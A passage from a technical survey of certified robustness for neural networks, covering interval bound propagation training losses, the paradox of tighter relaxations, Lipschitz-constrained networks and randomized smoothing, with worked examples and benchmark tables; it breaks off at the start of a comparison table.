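Adversarial and certified training share the min-max goal described earlier, which is to minimize the average worst-case loss within ε of each training example. Computing that worst-case loss exactly is as hard as verification, so adversarial training uses a lower bound found by an attack, while certified training uses an upper bound from bound propagation.

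For each wrong class i, let the margin mᵢ be the score of the true class minus the score of class i. The cross-entropy loss is then

L = ln(1 + Σ e^(−mᵢ)),

where the sum runs over the wrong classes. The loss falls whenever a margin rises. If IBP proves a lower limit on every margin, putting those limits into the formula gives an upper bound on the loss across the whole neighbourhood:

loss at the attack's input ≤ worst-case loss ≤ loss at the proved margins.

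Suppose there are two classes. The lowest margin an attack finds is 1.5, and IBP proves that the margin is never below −1. The corresponding losses are ln(1 + e^(−1.5)) = 0.201 and ln(1 + e^1) = 1.313, and the true worst case lies between them. The network may well be robust here, but the interval bound doesn't prove it, because a proof would need a positive lower bound on the margin.

Training can reduce the figure of 1.313 by making the network more robust or by making its intervals more accurate. The small network used earlier, y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), shows the second effect. Its true maximum is 2, but IBP gives an upper bound of 4 because it does not account for x₂ cancelling out. If both weights on x₂ were zero, the network would compute 2·ReLU(x₁), whose maximum is also 2, and IBP would find that maximum exactly.

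Interval training therefore discourages weights whose effects cancel, even when the cancellation helps the network distinguish classes. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (Balauca, Müller and colleagues, 2024) describes this as severe regularisation that limits the network's effective capacity and lowers its standard accuracy.

### The losses in use

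Five losses account for most of the results below.

| Method | What the loss is computed from | Upper bound on the worst-case loss? |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | interval margins over the whole neighbourhood | yes |
| CROWN-IBP | intervals for the hidden layers, linear relaxation for the output | yes |
| SABR | interval margins over a small box near the attack's input | no |
| MTL-IBP | (1 − α) × attack loss + α × IBP loss | no |
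| CC-IBP | the loss at (1 − α) × attack margins + α × IBP margins | no |

Intervals in an untrained deep network are extremely wide, so training cannot start at the full radius. IBP training begins with the ordinary loss and gradually shifts weight to the interval loss while the radius ε grows from zero. During this shift, the combined loss isn't an upper bound on the worst-case loss. In De Palma's CIFAR-10 runs at 2/255, the shift takes 80 of the 160 passes over the data. CROWN-IBP usually also shifts from its own bounds to plain IBP.

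MTL-IBP and CC-IBP mix the two sides of the inequality. With α = 0.1, the MTL-IBP loss in the example is

0.9 × 0.201 + 0.1 × 1.313 = 0.313.

CC-IBP mixes the margins before computing the loss. The mixed margin is 0.9 × 1.5 + 0.1 × (−1) = 1.25, which gives a loss of 0.252. The same α therefore has a different effect in each method. In this example, the interval margin contributes 31% of the gradient in MTL-IBP but only 10% in CC-IBP.

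In practice, α can be tiny. De Palma used 0.004 for MTL-IBP and 0.01 for CC-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, but 0.5 for both at 8/255. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) found that as they lowered α in a similar loss, accuracy on both clean and attacked images kept rising. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then dropped steeply once the interval term became too weak.

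### Why the proof has to come afterwards

A mixed loss can be low even when the network is not robust. Suppose the true lowest margin in the example is −0.5, at an input that the attack missed. The worst-case loss is then 0.974, but MTL-IBP still gives 0.313 and CC-IBP 0.252. With two classes, a correct prediction has a loss below ln 2 = 0.693, so both values could also come from a network that classifies every input in this neighbourhood correctly.

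SABR's upper limit also depends on the attack. In the small network example, inputs lie in [−1, 1] and SABR's box is a quarter as wide as the full one. If the attack finds the maximum at (1, 0), SABR centres its box at (0.75, 0) and gets an upper limit of 2.5. If the attack starts at (−1, 0), it stays there because the gradient is zero. The box around (−0.75, 0) then gives a limit of 0, although the network reaches 2 elsewhere.

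Some implementations do not keep the lower bound either. For CC-IBP at 2/255, De Palma ran the attack over a region 2.1 times as wide as the one the verifier later checks, so the attack's loss can exceed the true worst case. Melis and colleagues describe the recent mixed losses as unsound but favourable approximations.

Unsoundness is acceptable in training because a verifier has to check the finished network on new images anyway. De Palma's procedure first tries IBP and CROWN on each test image, then runs a PGD attack to look for a counterexample, and finally runs branch and bound for up to 600 seconds. Branch and bound can prove properties that intervals alone cannot, so training no longer has to make the intervals tight enough for a proof.

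### Why do loose intervals often train better?

Early experiments found that the tightest available bounds were not the best ones to train with. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same MNIST network with several relaxations and measured the share of images each could certify when pixels change by up to 0.3. They measured each relaxation's tightness separately, by how many images it certified on an ordinarily trained network across a range of radii.

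| Relaxation | Tightness | Certified after training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8 |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7 |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 75.4 |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8 |
| CROWN / DeepPoly | 3.36 | 70.2 |

hBox uses intervals only for unstable ReLUs and treats everything else exactly, so it is strictly tighter than IBP. That makes its lower score puzzling. Take the best weights that any IBP training could find. hBox would certify every image that IBP certifies on those weights, so the best possible hBox result is at least as good. Jovanović and colleagues conclude that the problem is optimisation: gradient descent finds worse weights when the loss comes from a tighter relaxation.

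They identify two causes, one of which is discontinuity. CROWN's lower line for an unstable ReLU depends on which side of zero the input range extends further, so a tiny change in a weight can switch the line. Balauca and colleagues illustrate this with the network ReLU(x + w) + 1, where x lies in [−1, 1] and w is the number being trained. Its true minimum is 1 for every w up to 1. CROWN's lower limit is also 1 when w is zero or negative, but it drops to w when w is just above zero. At w = 0.1 the limit is 0.1, and the gradient does not reflect that a small decrease in w would raise the limit to 1. IBP gives a lower limit of exactly 1 for every w up to 1.

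The other cause is sensitivity, meaning that the loss changes in a strongly non-linear way as the weights change, which creates more poor local minima. DeepZ's loss has no jumps, so sensitivity must explain its low score.

The size of the paradox depends on the setting. Jovanović and colleagues certified each network with the relaxation used to train it, which could put some methods at a disadvantage. Balauca and colleagues used a complete verifier for all networks. On a small three-layer network, IBP beat DeepPoly by 77.2% to 66.7% on MNIST at radius 0.3, but by only one percentage point on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. On a five-layer network at 2/255, DeepPoly certified 53.2% and IBP 45.4%. Loose bounds therefore help most clearly at large radii, which Balauca and colleagues suggest require heavier regularisation anyway.

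### Smoothing the loss

Averaging the loss over nearby weights should help if the difficulty comes from jumps and local minima in the loss. Balauca and colleagues replace the loss L(θ) with the average of L(θ + ε), where ε is Gaussian noise added to the weights θ. They prove that the averaged loss is continuous and differentiable under mild conditions, and that its local minima are less sharp. However, too much noise also flattens the useful minima.

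They estimate the average in two ways. One compares the loss at pairs of opposite random changes to the weights and needs no gradient, so it works with any relaxation but is very slow. The other averages ordinary gradients at two randomly altered copies of the network, which only doubles the cost of each step. With this second method they obtained the following results on CIFAR-10 at 2/255:

| Network | Training | Standard accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
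|---|---|---|---|
| Five layers, 281,000 parameters | IBP | 54.92 | 45.36 |
| | MTL-IBP | 67.03 | 53.81 |
| | DeepPoly | 65.43 | 53.16 |
| | DeepPoly, smoothed | 67.88 | 54.91 |
| Wider, 1.25 million parameters | MTL-IBP | 70.60 | 56.36 |
| | DeepPoly, smoothed | 72.64 | 59.34 |

Smoothed DeepPoly performs best on both networks, but they are smaller than CNN7, the standard network in this field, which has seven layers and about 17 million parameters. MTL-IBP certifies more than 63% of images with CNN7, while training with DeepPoly still takes too much computation at that size. Smoothing also does not give tight bounds an advantage at larger radii. On the three-layer network at 8/255, smoothed DeepPoly certified 22.2% of images, against 25.7% for IBP with ordinary gradients.

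### What intervals cannot represent

Better optimisation cannot remove every limit, because some functions don't suit interval analysis. The absolute value of x is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). On [−1, 1] its maximum is 1, but IBP gives 2 because it bounds each term separately and each can reach 1. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) cites a proof that no way of writing convex piecewise-linear functions as ReLU networks makes interval analysis exact for all of them. Interval analysis can be exact for piecewise-linear functions of one input that only rise or only fall.

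When one class lies between two regions of another, a classifier needs a function that changes direction, such as one that rises and then falls. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021) proves that no ReLU network can completely provably classify certain one-dimensional datasets of three points using interval arithmetic. With a single hidden layer, interval proofs fail on simple datasets even when completeness is not required. When no interval proof is needed, one hidden layer is enough to approximate any continuous function.

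Jovanović and colleagues cite a more encouraging theorem from 2020, which shows that networks certified by IBP can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. The theorem allows a small error, so it doesn't contradict the negative results. It also doesn't guarantee that gradient descent will find the right weights, and Jovanović and colleagues note that certified robustness in practice is far below this theoretical limit.

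Tighter relaxations can exactly analyse networks that represent a wider range of functions. DeepPoly can do this with suitable networks for convex piecewise-linear functions of one input, and multi-neuron relaxations can do it for all piecewise-linear functions of one input, using a single layer. But *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024) shows that even multi-neuron relaxations are incomplete for general ReLU networks. They can be made complete by adding a polynomial number of carefully designed ReLU neurons to the network or by splitting the input region into convex pieces. With single-neuron relaxations, the first method is impossible and the second needs more pieces. These results suggest training networks specifically for multi-neuron verification, though the computation such relaxations require makes that difficult.

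### How much accuracy does certification cost?

De Palma tried to recover some of the lost accuracy with CC-Dist, which trains a network to learn from a better one. CC-Dist first trains a teacher only against attacks. It then trains a student of the same design with the CC-IBP loss plus a penalty for differing from the teacher in its features, the values that enter the last layer. To compute the penalty, CC-Dist mixes the student's features under attack with their interval limits, in the same proportion α as the main loss, and takes the squared distance from the teacher's features to the farther end of each resulting range.

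The table gives averages over six runs with 95% confidence intervals. The AutoAttack column shows the share of images still classified correctly under AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks. TinyImageNet has 200 classes and ImageNet64 has 1,000, both with images of 64 by 64 pixels.

| Dataset and radius | Training | Standard (%) | AutoAttack (%) | Certified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
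| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CC-Dist | 81.59 ± 0.15 | 70.62 ± 0.17 | 64.43 ± 0.24 |
| | CC-IBP | 79.83 ± 0.29 | 69.03 ± 0.31 | 63.51 ± 0.25 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CC-Dist | 55.18 ± 0.25 | 36.40 ± 0.35 | 35.05 ± 0.50 |
| | CC-IBP | 54.13 ± 0.32 | 36.06 ± 0.42 | 34.89 ± 0.39 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CC-Dist | 43.86 ± 0.21 | 32.30 ± 0.07 | 27.61 ± 0.21 |
| | CC-IBP | 41.31 ± 0.40 | 30.00 ± 0.25 | 26.45 ± 0.24 |
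| ImageNet64, 1/255 | CC-Dist | 28.62 ± 0.94 | 18.35 ± 0.69 | 14.12 ± 0.19 |
| | CC-IBP | 26.41 ± 0.95 | 16.75 ± 0.52 | 13.56 ± 0.15 |

The teacher raises standard accuracy in most cases, but by only one to three percentage points. At 8/255 it makes no clear difference to certified accuracy. De Palma also compared each student with its teacher to measure how much accuracy the student still lacks, using one run of each experiment. Verifying the teachers is slow, so De Palma ran the verifier on only the first 500 test images for this comparison.

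| Dataset and radius | Network | Standard (%) | AutoAttack (%) | Certified, 500 images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | teacher | 88.23 | 73.26 | 1.2 |
| | student | 81.55 | 70.71 | 64.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | teacher | 78.16 | 41.62 | 0.0 |
| | student | 55.13 | 36.80 | 35.8 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | teacher | 47.18 | 34.17 | 17.4 |
| | student | 43.78 | 32.30 | 32.6 |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | teacher | 40.30 | 25.34 | 0.0 |
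| | student | 28.17 | 17.87 | 5.6 |

A verifier can confirm the CIFAR-10 teacher's robustness on only 1.2% of images, but strong attacks leave 73% of its predictions intact, so its true robust accuracy could lie almost anywhere between the two figures. For the student, the range is only about six points wide. The main benefit of certified training at 2/255 is that a verifier can confirm most of the student's robustness, although the student does slightly worse than the teacher under attack. At 8/255, making robustness verifiable in this way lowers standard accuracy by 23 points.

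The first 500 images are enough to show the contrast between teacher and student, but they give poor estimates of certified accuracy on the harder datasets. The ImageNet64 student scores 5.6% on those images and 14.0% on the full test set, while the TinyImageNet student scores 32.6% and 27.9%.

Scaling up also takes more computing time. On one graphics processor, De Palma's training runs took from about five hours for CIFAR-10 to four days for ImageNet64. Verification took from under eight hours to about twelve days.

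### How much of the progress is tuning?

Most papers on certified training report one network per method, which shows only one of many possible compromises between standard and certified accuracy. A new method may look better only because its developers tuned it more carefully or preferred a different compromise. CTBench, a shared code library and benchmark, addressed part of this problem by searching systematically for good settings, with up to 250 trials. This raised the certified accuracy of several older methods, but the search optimized only certified accuracy and sometimes greatly reduced standard accuracy.

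Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, instead compare fronts of trade-offs between standard and certified accuracy. A network belongs to the front if no other network found is at least as good on both measures and better on one. For each method and benchmark, they ran 300 trials with an optimiser that adjusts all the training settings together. They used quick bounds to guide the search, then verified the best candidates using α,β-CROWN with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The table compares the CTBench results with one network from each new front, all using CNN7. Each cell gives standard accuracy, then certified accuracy, in percent.

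| Method | 2/255: CTBench | 2/255: retuned | 8/255: CTBench | 8/255: retuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49 / 55.99 | 69.18 / 55.99 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 50.98 / 35.35 |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.60 / 57.11 | 76.33 / 60.94 | 48.25 / 32.59 | 52.47 / 34.41 |
| SABR | 77.86 / 63.61 | 80.15 / 64.44 | 52.71 / 35.34 | 56.06 / 34.26 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82 / 64.41 | 79.87 / 64.54 | 54.28 / 35.41 | 54.18 / 35.27 |

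CROWN-IBP gains most at a radius of 2/255, where it now beats plain IBP by a wide margin. This is further evidence that tighter bounds can help training when the radius is small. SABR is generally the best choice at this radius for high standard accuracy, and MTL-IBP for the highest certified accuracy, although the difference is slight.

At a radius of 8/255, every method contributes at least one network to the combined front, including plain IBP from 2018. A 2021 version of IBP reached 34.97% certified accuracy. CC-Dist's best reported figure is 35.52%, and AD-CERT, the distillation method of Melis and colleagues, reaches 35.84%. These methods have therefore gained less than one percentage point of certified accuracy in five years, though their standard accuracy has improved by five or six points. SortNet, whose design limits how fast its output can change, reaches 40.39% certified accuracy.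 De Palma suggests that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at this radius.

Careful tuning also narrows the apparent lead of the newest methods. One retuned SABR network has 81.96% standard and 64.11% certified accuracy at 2/255, close to CC-Dist's 81.59% and 64.43%. On TinyImageNet, retuned MTL-IBP reaches 30.67% certified accuracy, more than CC-Dist or AD-CERT. These results make it harder to tell which method is best, but learning from a teacher may still help, since De Palma's comparison with CC-IBP used the same code and almost the same settings.

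Results can also change when another team repeats them. AD-CERT matches the teacher's output probabilities rather than its features. Melis and colleagues reran CC-Dist in their own setup, with AD-CERT's settings and teacher, and it certified 59.8% at 2/255 instead of the published 64.6%, compared with 65.2% for AD-CERT. They acknowledge that further tuning of CC-Dist and its teacher might reduce the gap.

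A more basic problem is that researchers commonly choose training settings by their results on the test images. De Palma does this for comparability, and so do Kaulen and colleagues in their main experiments. Kaulen and colleagues then repeated the CIFAR-10 search with a fifth of the training images held out for validation. At 2/255, every resulting front was strictly worse than the one tuned on the test set, and at 8/255 almost all of them were. They conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated how well certified training generalises. Part of the drop may instead come from having fewer images to train on. A comparison with equal amounts of training data would separate the two effects.

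Fair comparisons can take less computing time. When Kaulen and colleagues cut the verifier's limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, the Pareto fronts stayed the same. For MTL-IBP at 2/255, total verification time fell from 1,311 hours to 208.

### Text and models with memory

Certified training can also apply to text, though so far on a small scale. Each word enters a network as a list of numbers called an embedding. One simple way to cover synonyms is to draw a box around the embeddings of each word and its permitted replacements, then propagate the boxes through the network. This takes only one box per word, even though the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length.

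Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, apply this to state-space models such as Mamba and to related recurrent networks, which read text one token at a time and keep a memory of fixed size. In the simplest case, each number h in the memory follows the rule

new h = a·h + u,

where a lies between 0 and 1 and u comes from the current input. If a is 0.9 and each u is uncertain by 0.01, the uncertainty in h settles at 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.1, however long the text is. Intervals therefore work well over time in these models. When a is itself uncertain, the calculation needs an extra term, but the interval still settles.

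Other recurrent models rotate their memory, and axis-aligned boxes bound rotated values loosely. In one of the paper's examples, each step rotates a pair of numbers by 45 degrees and shrinks it by about 15%. The smallest axis-aligned box around the result is wider than the previous box, so the interval grows by 20% per step even though the real uncertainty shrinks. After 50 steps, the uncertainty is less than a thousandth of its initial size, but its box is about 9,000 times as wide as at the start. Using discs instead of boxes solves the problem for fixed rotations. Intervals also fail over long distances in LSTMs and GRUs, two older kinds of recurrent network.

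Xie and Alanwar trained two-layer models of width 64 to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They cut the reviews to 512 tokens and allowed up to eight synonyms for each word. Ordinary training gave 86% to 91% accuracy, but IBP could not certify any review under synonym substitution. In separate tests with very small perturbations, IBP overstated the loss of margin by factors of 508 to 178,000 on the ordinary models. Certified training made the intervals far more accurate, lowering the factor to between 1.65 and 2.01.

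In Mamba and in minGRU, a simplified GRU, training can lower a robust loss computed on short reviews by slowing memory channels down, so that the uncertainty appears only in much longer texts. A channel whose decay factor *a* is close to 1 absorbs each input very slowly. With *a* = 0.9999, it reaches only 5% of its final level after 512 tokens.

Xie and Alanwar close the loophole by adding a term to the loss that covers a passage repeated any number of times before the review. With this term and a cap on how slowly channels forget, the minGRU-type models averaged 83.7% accuracy over three runs. For 72.2% of reviews, the prediction was provably correct for every number of repetitions and every permitted choice of synonyms. Mamba did worse, with accuracy below 78% in two of three runs.

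These certificates cover repetitions of one given passage, not arbitrary long texts. When Xie and Alanwar allowed any sequence built from a set of 8 or 64 tokens, they could certify none of the reviews. The capped models' memory also retains no detectable evidence of a review after 4,096 more tokens. On a task that required a longer memory, only a much looser cap preserved both the certificates and most of the information the model had to retain.

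## What do Lipschitz bounds and randomized smoothing certify?

A Lipschitz bound limits how fast a network's scores can change, so it certifies that the prediction stays the same within some distance of an input. Randomized smoothing certifies the majority vote of a network over many noisy copies of the input, rather than the network itself. Neither method has to follow bounds through individual neurons, so both work on much larger networks than those in the last section. De Palma notes that both are most effective for Euclidean (l2) distance.

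### From a Lipschitz constant to a radius

A function F has Lipschitz constant L if

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖ for every x and x′.

This extends the earlier Lipschitz robustness rule to all pairs of inputs. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on these networks, give a certificate that needs only L and the network's two highest scores. Call the gap between those scores the margin. If the list of scores moves by a distance r, the margin shrinks most when the top score falls by r/√2 and the second rises by r/√2, which is a loss of √2·r. When the input moves by d, r is at most L·d, so the prediction can't change as long as

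d < margin / (√2·L).

With L = 1 and top scores of 1.2 and 0.5, the certified radius is 0.7/1.414, or about 0.49. The network has to compute its scores anyway, so the certificate requires almost no extra computation.

A large margin guarantees little robustness if L is large too. Brau and colleagues compared an ordinary network with a Lipschitz-bounded one around the same CIFAR-10 photograph. The ordinary network's margin was 10.2, but it fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. The bounded network had a certified radius of about 0.24.

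Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of a network's layers gives an upper bound on L, but for ordinary networks the bound is usually far too high. Suppose one layer multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1, but each layer has a constant of 10, so the bound is 100.

### Building layers with constant 1

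The Lipschitz constant of a linear layer is the largest singular value of its weight matrix W, which is the greatest factor by which W can lengthen a vector. ReLU has a constant of 1. If every layer has a constant of at most 1, so does the whole network.

Designers usually make W orthogonal, so that it rotates or reflects vectors without changing their Euclidean length. A product of orthogonal matrices is also orthogonal, which avoids the waste in the example above. The method suits l2 distance because W preserves Euclidean length but can change a vector's largest coordinate. For example, rotating the point (1, 1) by 45 degrees can move it to about (1.41, 0), which raises its largest coordinate from 1 to about 1.41.

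One way to make W nearly orthogonal is to add the penalty (β/2)‖WᵀW − I‖² to the loss, where I is the identity matrix. The penalty competes with the classification loss, so W is generally not exactly orthogonal and the Lipschitz constant is not strictly guaranteed. Many later methods instead compute W from unrestricted parameters θ, using a formula such as W = exp(θ − θᵀ), which is orthogonal for every θ. In two dimensions, θ − θᵀ is determined by a single number a, and W is a rotation by an angle of a radians.

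Another option is to divide W by its largest singular value. Power iteration, the usual algorithm for estimating that value, approaches it from below. Brau and colleagues warn that stopping the iteration early makes L too small and the certified radius too large.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) trains orthogonal matrices directly, with an optimiser whose steps move along the set of orthogonal matrices. Each step uses a matrix exponential, which a few terms of a series approximate well enough because the step is small. After each pass over the data, the optimiser resets each matrix to the nearest orthogonal one. Hu and colleagues prove that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves length only if it shifts the image, possibly with its sign reversed. LipNeXt therefore has no ordinary convolutions and mixes neighbouring pixels by shifting some of its channels by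 one position. Without the shifts, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0% to 62.2%.

The multiplications in attention make transformers hard to verify. They also leave attention without a Lipschitz constant over the whole input space, just as x² has none because it gets steeper without limit as x grows. Researchers have designed replacements for attention that do have one, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

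A network with Lipschitz constant 1 can still have margins close to zero, so training also has to widen them. A simple loss for this is max(0, √2·ε − margin), where the margin is the true class's score minus the highest other score. The loss reaches zero once the image is certified at radius ε.

### How accurate are Lipschitz networks?

Researchers usually test these networks on CIFAR-10 at l2 radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, or about 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42. A perturbation reaches the smallest radius if it changes one colour value by 36 levels (out of 255) or all 3,072 values by 0.65 levels each. The table gives percentages for LipNeXt, with certified accuracy in the last three columns.

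| Training images | Parameters | Standard | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| original only | 64 million | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| original only | 256 million | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| with generated images | 256 million | 88.2 | 79.2 | 68.0 | 54.9 |
| with generated images | 512 million | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

When trained only on the original images, the larger network does worse at the two larger radii, which Hu and colleagues attribute to overfitting on a small dataset. Adding training images from a diffusion model (a type of image generator) raises the 256-million-parameter network's certified accuracy by 6 points at the smallest radius and almost 12 at the largest. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the training set added about five points of certified accuracy. Such gains can't continue indefinitely,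 because each one requires doubling the data again.

ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, is much harder. A LipNeXt network with 2 billion parameters reached 57.0% standard accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255. A second LipNeXt network, trained for a radius of 1, reached 41.0% standard and 22.4% certified accuracy, compared with 14.2% certified accuracy for an earlier Lipschitz network. A much smaller network can come close at the smaller radius. The earlier BRONet, with 86 million parameters, reached 40.7% certified accuracy at 36/255, though it had the help of generated images, which LipNeXt did not use on ImageNet.

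Some designs also add little training time. *Orthogonium* (2025), a software library of such layers, reports a slowdown of about 10% on ImageNet compared with ordinary convolutions.

These results don't transfer well to l-infinity distance. If each value of a CIFAR-10 image may change by up to 2/255, the corners of the resulting box are at an l2 distance of 0.435 from its centre, so an l2 certificate needs at least that radius to cover the box. The best LipNeXt network certifies 55.8% of images at the slightly smaller radius of 0.424, whereas the best networks trained with interval bounds certify more than 64% for the whole box. The l2 certificate also covers some changes outside the box, such as a change of 100/255 in a single value.

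### Certifying a majority vote

Randomized smoothing starts from any classifier f and defines a new classifier g. To classify x, g adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every input value and returns the class that f is most likely to choose:

g(x) = the class c with the highest probability that f(x + noise) = c.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how stable g is. If f chooses the top class with probability at least p_A and every other class with probability at most p_B, then g's answer stays the same for every perturbation with l2 length below

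R = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The probabilities of the other classes sum to at most 1 − p_A, so p_B can be set to 1 − p_A, and the formula becomes R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and the certified radius is 0.64.

To see why, think of the noisy copies as a cloud centred on x, with f choosing class A on at least 90% of it. Moving the input moves the cloud. The most damaging f would give the wrong class exactly where the moved cloud is densest compared with the original, which is far out in the direction of the move. In the worst case, then, f has a flat boundary perpendicular to that direction, with class A on the near side. For 90% of the original cloud to lie on the near side, the boundary must be 1.28σ = 0.64 from x. After a move of length d, the share on the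 near side is

Φ(1.28 − d/σ).

This probability is still 75% at d = 0.3 and falls to 50% at d = 0.64, where class A loses its majority. An f with this flat boundary makes g change its answer just beyond 0.64, so nobody can prove a larger radius from p_A alone.

The radius also follows from a Lipschitz bound. For any f, applying Φ⁻¹ to the probability that f chooses A under noise gives a function of the input with Lipschitz constant 1/σ. In the example, this function is 1.28 at the original input and falls by at most 2 per unit of distance, so it stays above zero, and the probability stays above one half, at any distance less than 0.64.

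The theorem holds for any f, including a network with attention layers or a chain of several models. But it certifies only the smoothed classifier g. The original network can remain as fragile as before, so anyone who wants the guarantee has to classify inputs with g's vote.

The network also has to recognise very noisy images. With σ = 0.5, the noise on a CIFAR-10 image has a typical length of about 28, more than 40 times the radius of 0.64. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained f on noisy images.

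### Sampling, confidence and abstention

No one can calculate p_A exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling. Their program first runs f on 100 noisy copies of the input to pick the likely top class. It then runs f on 100,000 fresh noisy copies, counts how many give that class, and uses the count to calculate a lower confidence bound on p_A. If the bound is above 1/2, the program returns the class and the radius. Otherwise it abstains.

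Cohen and colleagues set the error rate α to 0.001, so for any given input, the program has at most a 0.1% chance of returning a radius that is too large. In a test on 10,000 images, this could produce about ten false certificates. Hu and colleagues consider such a rate unsuitable for security-critical uses and note that lowering it requires more samples. However, Cohen and colleagues found that certified accuracy was not very sensitive to α.

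The number of samples limits the radius even if every copy gets the same label. In that case the lower bound on p_A is α^(1/n) for n copies, which gives these limits for σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001:

| Noisy copies | Lower bound on p_A | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 1.91 |

Predicting a class without a radius takes fewer samples, but the program may still abstain when the vote is close. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues' program abstained on 12% of images with 100 samples, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can exploit this with a perturbation just inside the certified radius, which cannot change the true majority but can bring the vote so close to a tie that the program abstains.

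### Can smoothing be made cheaper?

Certifying one ImageNet image took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds, while a prediction from 100 noisy copies took 0.15 seconds. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) calculate in *RRISE* that certifying 50,000 images at that speed would take more than 1,500 hours on one graphics processor. The runs are independent, so many processors can share them, but the total computation stays the same. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with calculations on a linear approximation of the network near the input, and reports certification almost ten times as fast.

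Park and colleagues train a copy of the network to predict the vote shares in a single pass. Using held-out images, they measure how much the copy overestimates the top share and subtract a correction large enough to offset the error in most cases. Certified accuracy stayed within 0.84 percentage points of that from full sampling. But the certificate applies to the majority vote, and the program returns the copy's answer. Because the calibration assumes that new images come from the same distribution as the held-out ones, it doesn't guarantee that the copy gives the same answer on an image an attacker has altered.

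Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, give a guarantee that covers perturbed inputs but holds only on average. They set the threshold of a test so that, on average, at most 5% of future inputs have a prediction that a perturbation has changed and the test still approves. On ImageNet at radius 0.14, the test approved 56.1% of images and ordinary smoothing certified 70.1%, counting both right and wrong predictions. The test needed 51 runs of the network per image, 50 of them to choose the label, compared with 2,000 for ordinary smoothing. The 5% limit applies across all inputs, so errors could be much more common in one class than in another.

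### Current results

Smoothing has become much more accurate since 2019, largely because f can now include a diffusion model that removes the noise before classification. The theorem applies to this combination without a new proof. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, found that the denoiser's errors push images away from what the classifier saw in training. They search for the noise that causes the most harmful errors and fine-tune the classifier on the results.

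The table compares certified accuracy on ImageNet, in percent. The 2019 figures come from Cohen and colleagues, the 2025 figures from Hedayatnia and colleagues, and the last column from LipNeXt.

| l2 radius | Smoothing, 2019 | Smoothing with a denoiser, 2025 | Lipschitz network, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | | | 41.2 |
| 0.5 | 49 | 74 | |
| 1.0 | 37 | 64 | 22.4 |
| 2.0 | 19 | 40 | |
| 3.0 | 12 | 29 | |

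Hedayatnia and colleagues tested only 100 ImageNet images, so the 74% has a margin of error of about nine points. Smoothing still has a large lead at radius 1, though part of it probably comes from the two large pretrained models inside f. At radius 0.14, Zargarbashi and colleagues report 56.1% certified accuracy for smoothing with a more ordinary network and 2,000 samples, compared with 35.0% for an older Lipschitz network. LipNeXt has since narrowed the gap by reaching 41.2%.

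On CIFAR-10, the methods are closer at small radii. Hedayatnia and colleagues certified 69.6% of 500 images at radius 0.25, 62.8% at 0.5 and 46.6% at 1.0. An older smoothing method, SmoothAdv, reached 74.9% at 0.25. LipNeXt reached 68.6% at 0.28 but only 55.8% at 0.42.

Smoothing also requires choosing a noise level, σ. With σ = 0.25, the certified radius is only 0.95 even if all 100,000 noisy copies receive the same label, while a larger σ destroys details that the classifier needs. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) chooses σ separately for each image. Because an attacker's perturbation could change this choice, the method uses a second smoothed model to choose σ and certifies that choice too. The final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii, and the two error probabilities add up. Compared with earlier methods that vary the noise, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10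 improved by a relative 15.6% at radius 0.5 and 20.0% at 0.75. Predictions took about 60% more computation than with standard smoothing.

### How the certificates differ

| | Bound propagation | Lipschitz network | Randomized smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
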